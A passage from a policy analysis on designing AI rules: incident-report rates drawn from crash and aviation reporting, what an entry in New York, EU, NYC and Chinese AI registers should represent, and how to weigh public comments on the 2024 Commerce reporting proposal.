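The first results covered about ten months, to May 2022. Companies reported 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, or 70%. It had a large number of these cars on the road, and they sent it crash data automatically, while some competitors learned of crashes only when a customer complained. Many headline writers treated the counts as a safety ranking despite these differences.

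The regulator warned that the figures were not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the distance driven. It also warned of duplicates, because a car's manufacturer, the supplier of its driving software and its operator might each report the same crash. Updates to reports added more entries.

AI incident reports will have the same problems unless the form prevents them. If one developer reports 20 incidents in a million agent runs and another reports five in 50,000, the first has four times as many incidents but a fifth of the rate. Developers should therefore report their total number of runs, perhaps quarterly, and how many of those runs they monitor. A shared incident number would let officials combine reports about the same incident from a developer, a testing company and a victim.

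Even a correct incident rate can make an honest developer look worse, since the developer with the best monitoring will find the most incidents. Officials should therefore be slow to publish rankings of developers.

The regulator amended its order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The last change extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and excluded minor automated-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. Three revisions in four years suggest that the first version was badly calibrated, but the regulator had data from real crashes to guide each change. CISA spent the same period trying to get its rule right before collecting any mandatory reports.

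The order also shows why a short first statement needs checking. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise's two early reports arrived on time but left out the dragging, so a regulator that checked only punctuality would have missed the problem. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million for the omission.

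### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

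The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports and now gets around 100,000 a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

NASA's analysts remove the reporter's name and other identifying details from a report before adding it to a public database. They date-stamp the part of the form with the reporter's name and return it to the reporter as proof of filing. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report in an enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

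The proof of filing is valuable. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence as long as the pilot:

- filed within ten days of the event, or of becoming aware of it
- broke the rule inadvertently, not deliberately
- did not commit a crime, cause an accident or show a lack of competence
- has no other recorded violation in the past five years

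Protecting people who report changes how a deadline works. A pilot who drifts off course has a strong reason to file within ten days, because filing brings protection. A developer in California has to weigh the risk of reporting against the risk that somebody discovers it failed to report.

The system also partly answers the overload objection, because it takes in 100,000 reports a year, more than five times the 18,000 that a carelessly drafted near-miss rule might produce from five AI developers. Two analysts screen each report within three working days, decide how urgently to handle it and combine reports of the same event. Because an AI agent's logs can run to thousands of pages, this approach would work for AI only if developers limited near-miss reports to a page or two and kept the logs in case analysts asked for them.

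Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw on systems in other fields to argue for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aviation does this, since airlines must report accidents to investigators regardless of what they voluntarily tell NASA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine systems in safety-critical industries, considers whether a regulator or a body without enforcement powers should receive the reports. For AI near misses, NIST would be a natural choice because it doesn't regulate the companies and the October practices name it as a recipient. But those practices also name the National Security Agency, and company lawyers may be more reluctant to report to an intelligence agency.

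Copying aviation's immunity is riskier. A pilot shares the danger of a mistake with the passengers and usually gains nothing from it, while an AI developer may save months by skipping a safeguard. A safe harbour for companies should therefore not cover incidents that harm other people or failures that the company knew about and had not fixed. Individual engineers are closer to the pilot's position, and a confidential channel for them would produce reports even when their employer preferred to wait.

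## How to register models and developers

An official who receives an incident report needs to know which model caused the incident and whom to call at the company. A register can supply both, but only if the law defines what one entry represents. An entry could be a company, a model, a single version of a model, a product built on the model, or one customer's use of that product. The rule "register your models" doesn't specify which, and the register can be a thousand times longer under one definition than under another.

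### One model, many possible entries

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model in three sizes and updates each size four times during the year. It distilled the two smaller models from the largest. Four hundred firms download a version and fine-tune it for their own products. Fifty of those products do work that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and each has 20 customers.

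| What one entry stands for | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Developer | 1 |
| Model, counting everything from one original training run | 1 |
| Version that the developer released | 15 |
| Version, including the firms' adaptations | 415 |
| Product on the market | 400 |
| High-risk product | 50 |
| Customer's use of a high-risk product | 1,000 |

The figure of 415 is low. If all 400 firms fine-tuned again after each update, there would be 2,015 entries, most soon out of date. Real model families can be far larger. By 2025, Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models that others had derived from its open Qwen models.

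An exact copy of an open-weight model isn't a new model, and an inspector can recognise it by comparing file hashes. But people routinely compress models to run them on cheaper chips, which changes the hash and leaves the behaviour almost the same. A register that relied on hashes would treat each compressed copy as a new model. The original developer usually can't help, because it doesn't know who holds the copies.

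Registering companies avoids these problems, but then an official can't use the register to find out what changed between March and June. That matters after an incident, because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A workable compromise is to register the developer, give each original model a permanent number, and have the developer list new versions of the model under that number. A firm that fine-tunes the model would cite the number and file its own entry only if it had changed the model a great deal.

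The EU already has most of what a registry needs. The European Commission treats everything a provider builds from one original training run as the same model, and its one-third test separates large modifications from small ones. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The model in the example would be a single entry on that list if it were powerful enough.

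New York lets developers decide when an updated model counts as a new version. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same update and only one publish a report. That inconsistency is tolerable in a duty to publish, since outsiders can read the company's test and object to it, but it would be a poor basis for fining a company over a missing registry entry.

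### New York's list of companies

New York's register lists only large frontier developers, those above both the compute and revenue thresholds. The law doesn't cover businesses that only use, host or build on someone else's model, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The 400 firms in the example would have nothing to file.

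In September 2026 the state said that registration would start in November, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The portal opened on 10 November, 52 days before the 1 January 2027 deadline, which is enough time for such a short form. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, requires the company's names, addresses and major owners, and three people who will answer officials' questions.

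A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only holders of 50% or more, and many public companies have none. A developer that had to name a dozen investors while private might not have to name any after going public.

The statute's list does not include the developer's models, though the office can ask for more information. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially. Releasing a new model does not by itself require renewal. The statute sets no deadline for reporting a change, so it is unclear when a late update becomes a violation.

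The deadline is awkward for a fast-growing company. The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a developer that first passed $500 million in 2026 becomes "large" on 1 January 2027, probably before its accountants have closed the books. The section has no grace period. A company near the threshold would be wise to file early and correct the filing later if necessary.

Large developers also pay for the office that supervises them, in "pro rata shares". The statute doesn't say in proportion to what, but the office can settle that by regulation. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight developers split that equally, each would pay $1.25 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a developer with 1% of the group's revenue would pay $100,000. A company that stays off the list raises everyone else's bill, which usefully gives its competitors a reason to point out that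 it's missing.

Reports of the penalty have been confusing. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) linked registration to fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences. But those figures come from a separate section on lawsuits by the attorney general. The registration section has its own penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, plus any unpaid share of the costs, which the office can impose only after a hearing. This daily penalty is in addition to any other, and the section on lawsuits covers a failure to "transmit a compliant document", which might include a disclosure statement. A company that never registers might therefore face both. Chip Dispatch reports that a spokesperson declined to say what the state would do in such a case. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports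 that the office handles certain disclosure and payment violations, while the attorney general sues over failures such as missing incident reports.

The daily penalty applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", but the law never defines that term. It does define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The context makes the intended meaning fairly clear, but the first company fined will probably raise the missing definition.

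The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed. On 12 November, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the portal required a login and that the state had named no registrants. This is unsurprising, since the duty was still seven weeks from taking effect. Once the list is public, anyone will be able to see whether a well-known company is missing, but the list won't help them find a developer whose large training run nobody has noticed.

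### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU database is organised by product. A provider must register itself and any high-risk system meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring, before putting the system on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but private companies don't have to. A job applicant could look up a recruitment tool and learn who made it, but not whether a particular company uses it. Police, migration and border-control systems go into a section that the public can't see, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

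Some companies will have to register without expecting to. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of a recruiting team that uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates. Building the agent potentially makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it may think of itself as a Microsoft customer.

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its own system is not high-risk even though it is meant for a listed use. The exemption covers systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or only prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A tool that converts CVs into a standard layout could probably use the exemption, but the recruiting team's agent couldn't, because ranking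 candidates from their personal data is profiling.

The provider makes this decision alone, before any official has seen the system. The original act still required the provider to write down its reasoning and register the system in the database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing the registration requirement. According to Fernández Hernández (2025), in *Modificacion del RIA*, the Commission argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a disproportionate burden. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that the change would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption when they shouldn't.

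*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) recounts that Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty and reduced the information that providers must enter. Lewis Silkin confirms that providers must still document their reasoning. The lawmakers were right to restore the duty, because providers have to write the assessment anyway and the entry adds little work. Without the entry, an authority would have to discover that a system existed before it could read the assessment. The Commission's argument also depends on every provider having judged its own system correctly, which is what an inspector would want to check.

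The database can't serve as a complete list until the postponed duties for Annex III systems begin. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the date as 2 December 2027. Before then, someone who searches for a recruitment tool and doesn't find it can't tell from its absence whether the tool exists or whether its provider has broken the law.

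### New York City's employers

New York City let employers exempt themselves from its hiring-software law without recording the exemption in any register. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

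The city's rules narrowed the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and defined that phrase strictly. The tool's output has to be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a conclusion people reached. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside an interview and a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply. It doesn't have to tell anyone that it made this decision or has the tool.

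For their 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit results from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't calculate a compliance rate because they, like job applicants, had no way to find out how many of the employers used tools that the law covers. The share of covered employers publishing audits could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 used such tools, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

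The city could have asked, but it mostly waited for complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department in charge of enforcement had received two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors phoned the city's information line with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

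The 17 are only potential violations, and the auditors may have read the law more broadly than a court would. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that the department could not reliably tell who was covered. Candidates were unlikely to alert the department by complaining, since few of them know that software has ranked them.

The city could have learned much more by requiring each large employer to declare, in one line, either that it used no scoring tool or that it used one and considered it exempt for a stated reason. It could then have sorted the 373 employers without a published audit into these two groups and checked them, starting with those that claimed an exemption. A false declaration is also easier to prove than a private misreading of the law, because inspectors can compare the document with the facts. The EU's rule for self-exempted systems works this way, although it still depends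 on the provider recognising that its product is on the act's list of sensitive uses.

### Filing before release

China's generative AI rules, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. The provider must complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration before launching the service. It applies to the regulator's provincial office and submits a security assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

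The technical standard for the assessment, published in 2024, is specific enough for an engineer to work from. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and the question bank at least 2,000 questions. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Much of the unacceptable content is political, so a developer elsewhere would want a different test. But applicants can run the whole test themselves before applying, which isn't possible under most safety rules.

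The Chinese procedure is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, but it works as an approval. A provider has to wait while officials examine its documents and test its service, and they can keep sending the application back. In New York, a developer meets its obligation by submitting a complete disclosure statement, and the law gives the office no stated ground for rejecting it.

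China handles adaptations with a second, lighter procedure. A company whose product calls a model that has already been through the filing registers the product with the local office. The regulator publishes both lists:

| Date | Services with a completed filing | Products registered locally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 |

Officials thus completed about 31 filings a month in 2025, not counting any they sent back. A product must display its model's name and filing number, so a user or an app store can check it in a minute. The lists don't show how many applicants failed or gave up, and the product count includes only those whose owners came forward.

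On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry sent platforms an advisory saying that they needed the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They had 15 days to report what they had done. The advisory listed no tests that a model had to pass and set no deadline for officials to answer. It also didn't define "unreliable", which could cover every language model, since they all make mistakes. Start-ups protested, and within days a minister said on social media that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although its text contained no such exception.

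On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirements for permission and a status report but still told platforms to label output that might be unreliable. Prior approval may have been unpopular in any form, but the original advisory would have failed even without opposition, because a company that wanted to obey could not find out whether its model needed permission or what evidence would earn it.

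### Matching the entry and the penalty to the purpose

New York's register is mainly a contact list, the EU's is mainly a public record, and China's is a record of permissions. Each kind of register needs different information and a different response when a company doesn't comply.

| Purpose | What an entry needs | When it must change | Penalty that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact list | Legal name, owners, someone who answers the phone | Within days of a change in staff or ownership | A daily fine that stops when the company files |
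| Public record | A permanent number, the intended use, the current version, any claimed exemption and the reason | With each significant version or new use | A large fine for false or missing entries, and publication of the correction |
| Permission | Test results, and access for officials to repeat the tests | Before any change that could alter the results | An order to stop offering the model |

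A contact list is nearly useless if the contacts have left the company. New York requires renewal after a "material change", but a compliance officer might not consider a colleague's new phone number material. Sending the company a short message each quarter asking it to confirm its three contacts would take little effort. The office could also call the numbers occasionally, including on weekends, since an incident may happen then.

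New York's fine of $1,000 a day is about right for this purpose. A developer that ignored the duty for a whole year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a large developer. That would not deter a company determined to hide, but a company gains very little by hiding its address. The same fine would not work in a scheme that required permission to launch, because a developer that expected to earn $1 million a day from an early launch would pay it. The regulator would need the power to stop the launch.

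The New York statute mixes a licence with a contact list. It forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement, as a licensing law would, but sets a fine suited to a contact list. This makes no difference in an ordinary case. Read literally, though, the statute makes it unlawful for a developer that misses its two-year renewal by a week to operate its models during that week, which may worry its customers' lawyers. A drafter who wants only a contact list should write "must file" and leave out the prohibition.

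A regulator can easily count the entries missing from a public register once it knows which products exist, but it can't judge from the form whether a claimed exemption is genuine. It would do better to draw a random sample of exempted systems each year and ask for their full assessments. If 1,000 systems claimed the exemption and 100 didn't deserve it, a random sample of 50 would contain about five of the undeserving systems, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in 200. Providers would know that somebody might read their reasoning, and the regulator would have an estimate of the error rate, which New York City still lacks.

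## How to use public comments to find faults in a draft rule

People often notice a rule's practical faults while it is still a draft. Commenters objected to India's 10% label and to the reach of the American cyber reporting rule before either was final, and objections to the EU's marking code led its drafters to make several duties optional. But comment files also contain complaints from companies that would dislike a rule however well an agency wrote it. This procedure helps to separate the two:

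1. Break each comment into separate points and sort them by the practical question they raise: who is covered, what they must measure or send, when, to whom, and who checks.
2. Separate "this cannot be done" from "this should not be done".
3. Compare the draft with the final text. Record whether the agency changed the wording, explained why it kept it, or did neither.
4. Once the rule is in force, check whether the predicted problem appeared.

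A comment that a requirement is unclear counts as an objection that it cannot be carried out. An objection is about implementability if the agency could satisfy the commenter by keeping the duty and changing only its wording or form. For example, a secure portal would resolve a complaint that email is unsafe, but not a complaint that the government has no business collecting the information.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

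In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a one-off survey in January 2024. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) and gave the public 30 days to comment.

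A company would have to report if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second

The executive order set the network speed at 100 gigabits and counted only machines in a single data centre, according to the wording quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). The draft rule narrowed the definition by raising the speed and widened it by dropping the single-site condition.

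| Step | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Email the bureau about current and planned activities | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answer the bureau's questions | 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete filing | 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions | 7 days |
| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Each of the next seven quarters |

The bureau had no standard form and would send each company questions about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The bureau could also ask about anything else relevant to safety or national security.

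It estimated that all this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year and that zero to 15 companies were over the thresholds. Fifteen companies would each spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter, while five would each spend 1,000 hours a year, so the total is little help in judging the burden on any one company.

### Sorting the objections

Most of the objections fit into a short table. The last column gives the smallest change that would answer each one.

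| Practical question | Objection | Kind | Smallest repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports? | Open-source projects may have no owner | Cannot | Name whoever pays for the training run |
| What counts? | "Training run" and "planned" are unclear | Cannot | Add up all training of one model; tie "planned" to an approved budget |
| What counts? | Computation is a poor measure of risk | Should not | A different trigger |
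| When? | Must a company report the same cluster every quarter? | Cannot | Allow a one-line "no change" |
| When? | Quarterly reports are too frequent | Mostly should not | Report twice a year |
| Where does it go? | Email is not secure enough | Cannot, safely | An encrypted portal |
| On what authority? | An emergency law doesn't justify permanent reporting | Should not | A new statute |

**Definitions.** CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, found the definition of a training run unclear and asked for a list of activities that don't count. The complaint was fair, because the draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data but didn't say whether several stages make one run. A developer could use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but if each stage was a separate run,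 neither would trigger a report. California later avoided this problem by adding together the operations from all stages.

CCIA wanted clarity so that companies would know what they could leave out. A company has little reason to point out a gap that lets it avoid a duty altogether, so industry commenters are more likely to identify vague or burdensome requirements than loopholes. An agency has to look for loopholes itself or hear about them from someone else.

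Mozilla (2024) asked when a project becomes "planned". The answer is unclear if a company has approved the budget for a training run five months away but has no chips for it yet. Mozilla also asked how the rule would apply to open-source projects that have no owner, and the Center for Data Innovation (2024) argued that such projects would find it hard to answer the questions about "ownership and possession" of weights. This fault in the wording would seldom have mattered in 2024, because a run of 10^26 operations then cost about $70 million, by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and whoever paid for it would have been easy to identify.

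The think tank also wanted to replace the compute threshold with one based on performance. That is an objection to the policy. Like Hooker's index, a performance test has the drawback that it can't be used until the model exists.

Supporters of the rule also found faults. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called the proposal valuable but pointed out that the draft would have companies describe measures that "improve performance" on red-team tests. On a test of how well a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a model that performs better is more dangerous. METR suggested "improve safety" instead. It also noticed that the introduction listed specific dangers to report on, including biological weapons and self-replication, but the binding text did not. Because METR wanted the rule to succeed, it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these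 problems.

The cluster threshold had a different weakness. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, calculated that a cluster just above the threshold could finish a 10^26 run in 11 days. It suggested a limit of 10^19 operations a second might fit better, because a cluster that size would take roughly a quarter of a year to finish the same run. Those figures assume chips run at their theoretical peak. At 40% utilisation, the runs would take about 29 days and nine and a half months respectively, which weakens the case for the lower limit. A company using a cluster below the threshold would still have had to report the training run itself.

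**Frequency.** CCIA and SIIA (2024), another technology trade association, asked for reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year. All three said that the bureau had underestimated the work. The Chamber explained that a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast demand. Dividing 83 hours a quarter among these five teams gives each about 17 hours, which seems low for technical answers that a lawyer has to approve.

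But none of the three gave its own estimate, though they could have asked their members how long the January survey took, which covered similar topics. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported quarterly reports and called their cost minimal compared with that of developing a large model. At $200 an hour, 333 hours would cost about $67,000, or 0.1% of a $70 million training run. Even ten times that cost would be only 1%. Cost is therefore a weak objection, although the specialists who can answer the questions may be hard to spare.

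Some groups thought quarterly reports were too slow. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to disclose unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week. The AI policy think tank IAPS recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that the bureau be able to request extra reports after a sudden advance. A short alert for unexpected events and a full report twice a year would have addressed most of both sides' concerns.

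CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions. An agency that accepted this request but kept the quarterly schedule would make the rule harder to follow. Suppose the bureau takes a week to respond at each step. A company that notifies on 15 April receives questions on 22 April and answers by 22 May. If it has to correct its answers and then clarify them, it finishes by 26 June, 19 days before the next notification. With 60 days to answer, it would finish on 26 July, after the next round had begun.

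All three business groups asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that hadn't changed. The proposal's introduction said a simple notification would be enough. The binding text mentioned only companies with no "applicable activities", and did not say whether continuing to operate a cluster counted as one. The commenters had found something the bureau intended but had not written into the rule.

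The draft told companies to email their notifications to a government inbox. SIIA warned that emailing an encrypted file and then its password gives both to anyone who breaks into the inbox. METR asked for end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing service. These groups disagreed about how much companies should report, so their agreement on this point is good evidence that the fault was real. Business groups also asked the bureau to state that the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The proposal already promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, so they were mostly asking for reassurance.

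**Legal authority.** The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, was meant for emergencies and that AI wasn't one. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought this objection was weak because the act gives the president broad power to collect information. But he noted that presidents had mainly used this power for one-off surveys, not permanent reporting. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but still urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

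The companies most likely to be covered were less hostile than this dispute suggests. Bullock found that none of the leading AI developers that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for twice-yearly reporting, more time to answer, clearer definitions and better security. OpenAI wanted limits on what the bureau could collect and how it could use the answers.

### How the proposal ended

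In October 2024 Bullock expected some version of the rule to survive unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he issued a new order requiring officials to identify actions taken under the old one that conflicted with the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). The reporting rule never became final, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

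The last two steps of the procedure are therefore impossible here. Nobody can know which objections the bureau would have accepted or how many hours a report would have taken. SIIA's warning that the bureau would collect more information than it could use also remains untested. A change of president ended the proposal before any company had to comply, so it is not an example of a rule that was too hard to carry out.

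Later rules provide some indirect evidence. Model providers send documents to the European Commission through a secure platform called EU SEND, and California also has a portal, so the email problem was easy to solve. California's quarterly risk summaries suggest that quarterly reporting is possible too, though writing a summary takes much less work than answering an open-ended list of questions.

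Commerce published no draft for comment when it next acted on advanced models. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that temporarily placed export controls on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on export control law, including a power to impose a licence requirement on a particular company by notifying it. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the bureau told Congress other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to. An article in Just Security criticised private directives of this kind for leaving industry and the public uninformed about the threat. They also prevent other developers from pointing out faults before the government sends the next one.

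### The European consultation on general-purpose models

Europe has a final text, so readers can compare the two versions. The Commission consulted on its guidelines for general-purpose models from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and published the final version on 18 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidelines on general-purpose AI models*. Providers then had 15 days before their duties began. The Commission invited comments from model providers, companies that build on their models, researchers, civil society and public authorities, according to its *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

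Hogan Lovells' *EU Commission seeks stakeholder contributions to shape guidelines on GPAI models* (2025) described the duties as open to a range of interpretations, starting with what counts as a general-purpose model. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* (2025) lists other topics in the draft, including how to estimate compute, when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, and which open-source models are exempt. Two of the tests changed considerably:

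| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When is a model probably general-purpose? | Above 10^22 operations, if it can generate text or images | Above 10^23, if it can generate language, or images or video from text |
| When does a modifier become a provider? | After using a third of the legal threshold | After using a third of the original model's compute; a third of the threshold only if that figure is unknown |

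These changes freed many small companies from the duties. Suppose a company fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^21 operations. The draft's limit was about 3.3 × 10^21, so the company would have counted as a provider. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the final limit is 2.4 × 10^23, and the company's fine-tuning uses 2% of that.

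It is harder to tell whether comments caused these changes. An American agency has to respond to significant comments when it issues a final rule, but the Commission had no such duty for these non-binding guidelines. Its own research centre was also advising it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* (2025) quotes the guidelines' aim to "increase legal clarity", but that doesn't explain why one threshold rose tenfold.

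The Commission published more for two earlier consultations, on the definition of an AI system and on prohibited uses. It released an analysis of the answers to each of 88 questions, according to IDPC (2025), Malta's data protection authority. That analysis completes most of the first step for the reader, but a summary may not show who said what. In a related consultation on general-purpose AI, somebody filed a formal request to see the 22 responses from model providers.

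### Who comments and who gets changes

Businesses write most of the comments on many American rules. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 federal standards for toxic air pollution. Industry submitted about 81% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. Companies also had far more contact with the agency than these groups did before it published its drafts, so the public file shows only part of their influence.

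In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with the outcomes of more than 30 federal rules. Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction business commenters wanted but did not appear to do so for other groups. Golden (1998) studied 11 rules and found no consistent advantage for business. Agencies in that study were most likely to make changes when commenters agreed with one another. Neither study can show that the changes were bad. Business comments may succeed because companies have influence or because they know more about how a rule would work, and the final text looks the same either way.

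This research is a reason to be careful with the third step. If an agency accepts an objection, we can conclude that the objection was persuasive or its author was powerful, but we can tell whether it was correct only from later events.

The number of comments is even less informative. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments opposing repeal under invented names.

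The FCC repealed the rules and said it had relied on the substance of the comments, not their number. A few specific comments mattered more than the millions of duplicates. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but ordered the agency to reconsider three issues, including public safety. Santa Clara County in California had warned that its emergency services depended on the internet access that the rules protected, and the court found that the agency hadn't properly addressed the warning.

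Sorting comments by the practical question they raise reduces the harm from mass submissions, because 8 million copies of one argument become a single entry. AI can now write millions of comments that all differ, so software that looks for identical text won't catch them. Reviewers who check each comment for a fault in the rule will still find that most of these comments don't identify one.

### Expertise or lobbying

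A company that tells a regulator a rule is impractical may be right. Officials have never managed a large training run, and nobody outside a company knows when its plans become firm. The arithmetic of India's label rule shows that an industry complaint can be correct even when the industry benefits from making it.

Companies also have a reason to say they can't follow a rule they dislike, since officials find it harder to dismiss a technical problem than a preference. In 1974 the American workplace safety agency limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer and is used to make plastic, to one part per million. Manufacturers had said they couldn't reach that level and plants would close. Most complied within about two years and spent roughly a quarter of what the agency's consultants had forecast.

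The commenter's identity doesn't settle the matter, but several kinds of evidence help:

- **A figure that somebody can check.** "The January survey took our staff 900 hours" would be much stronger than "far more than 333".
- **Agreement from opponents.** Trade associations and safety groups all distrusted the email inbox, while only the business groups wanted less frequent reports.
- **A repair that keeps the duty.** CCIA's request for a short statement that a cluster was still operating would have cost the government nothing. A company that rejects every possible wording probably objects to the rule itself.
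- **The company's conduct elsewhere.** If it already sends similar information to another government, it can't easily claim that the task is impossible.

None of this is decisive alone. A small company may have no staff to count hours, and rivals may share an interest in weaker rules. To get better evidence, an agency could use its request for comments to require anyone who calls a deadline unworkable to list the steps involved and how long each takes.

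An agency could also test a draft rule before finishing it. Commerce could have given five companies the same fictional case, such as a model trained in two stages on a cluster that its owner had already reported, and asked each to fill in a notification. If the companies had disagreed about whether they had to report, the definition would have needed revision. The bureau could also have replaced its guess of 5,000 hours with the time they took. The exercise would have taken only a few days for companies that had already answered one survey.

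## Legal authority, staff and start dates

The Commerce Department's reporting rule ended with the executive order behind it, and better wording would not have kept it in place. Even a rule that companies could follow needs lasting legal authority, a regulator with enough staff, and a start date after the standards and forms it relies on are ready.

### What a duty rests on

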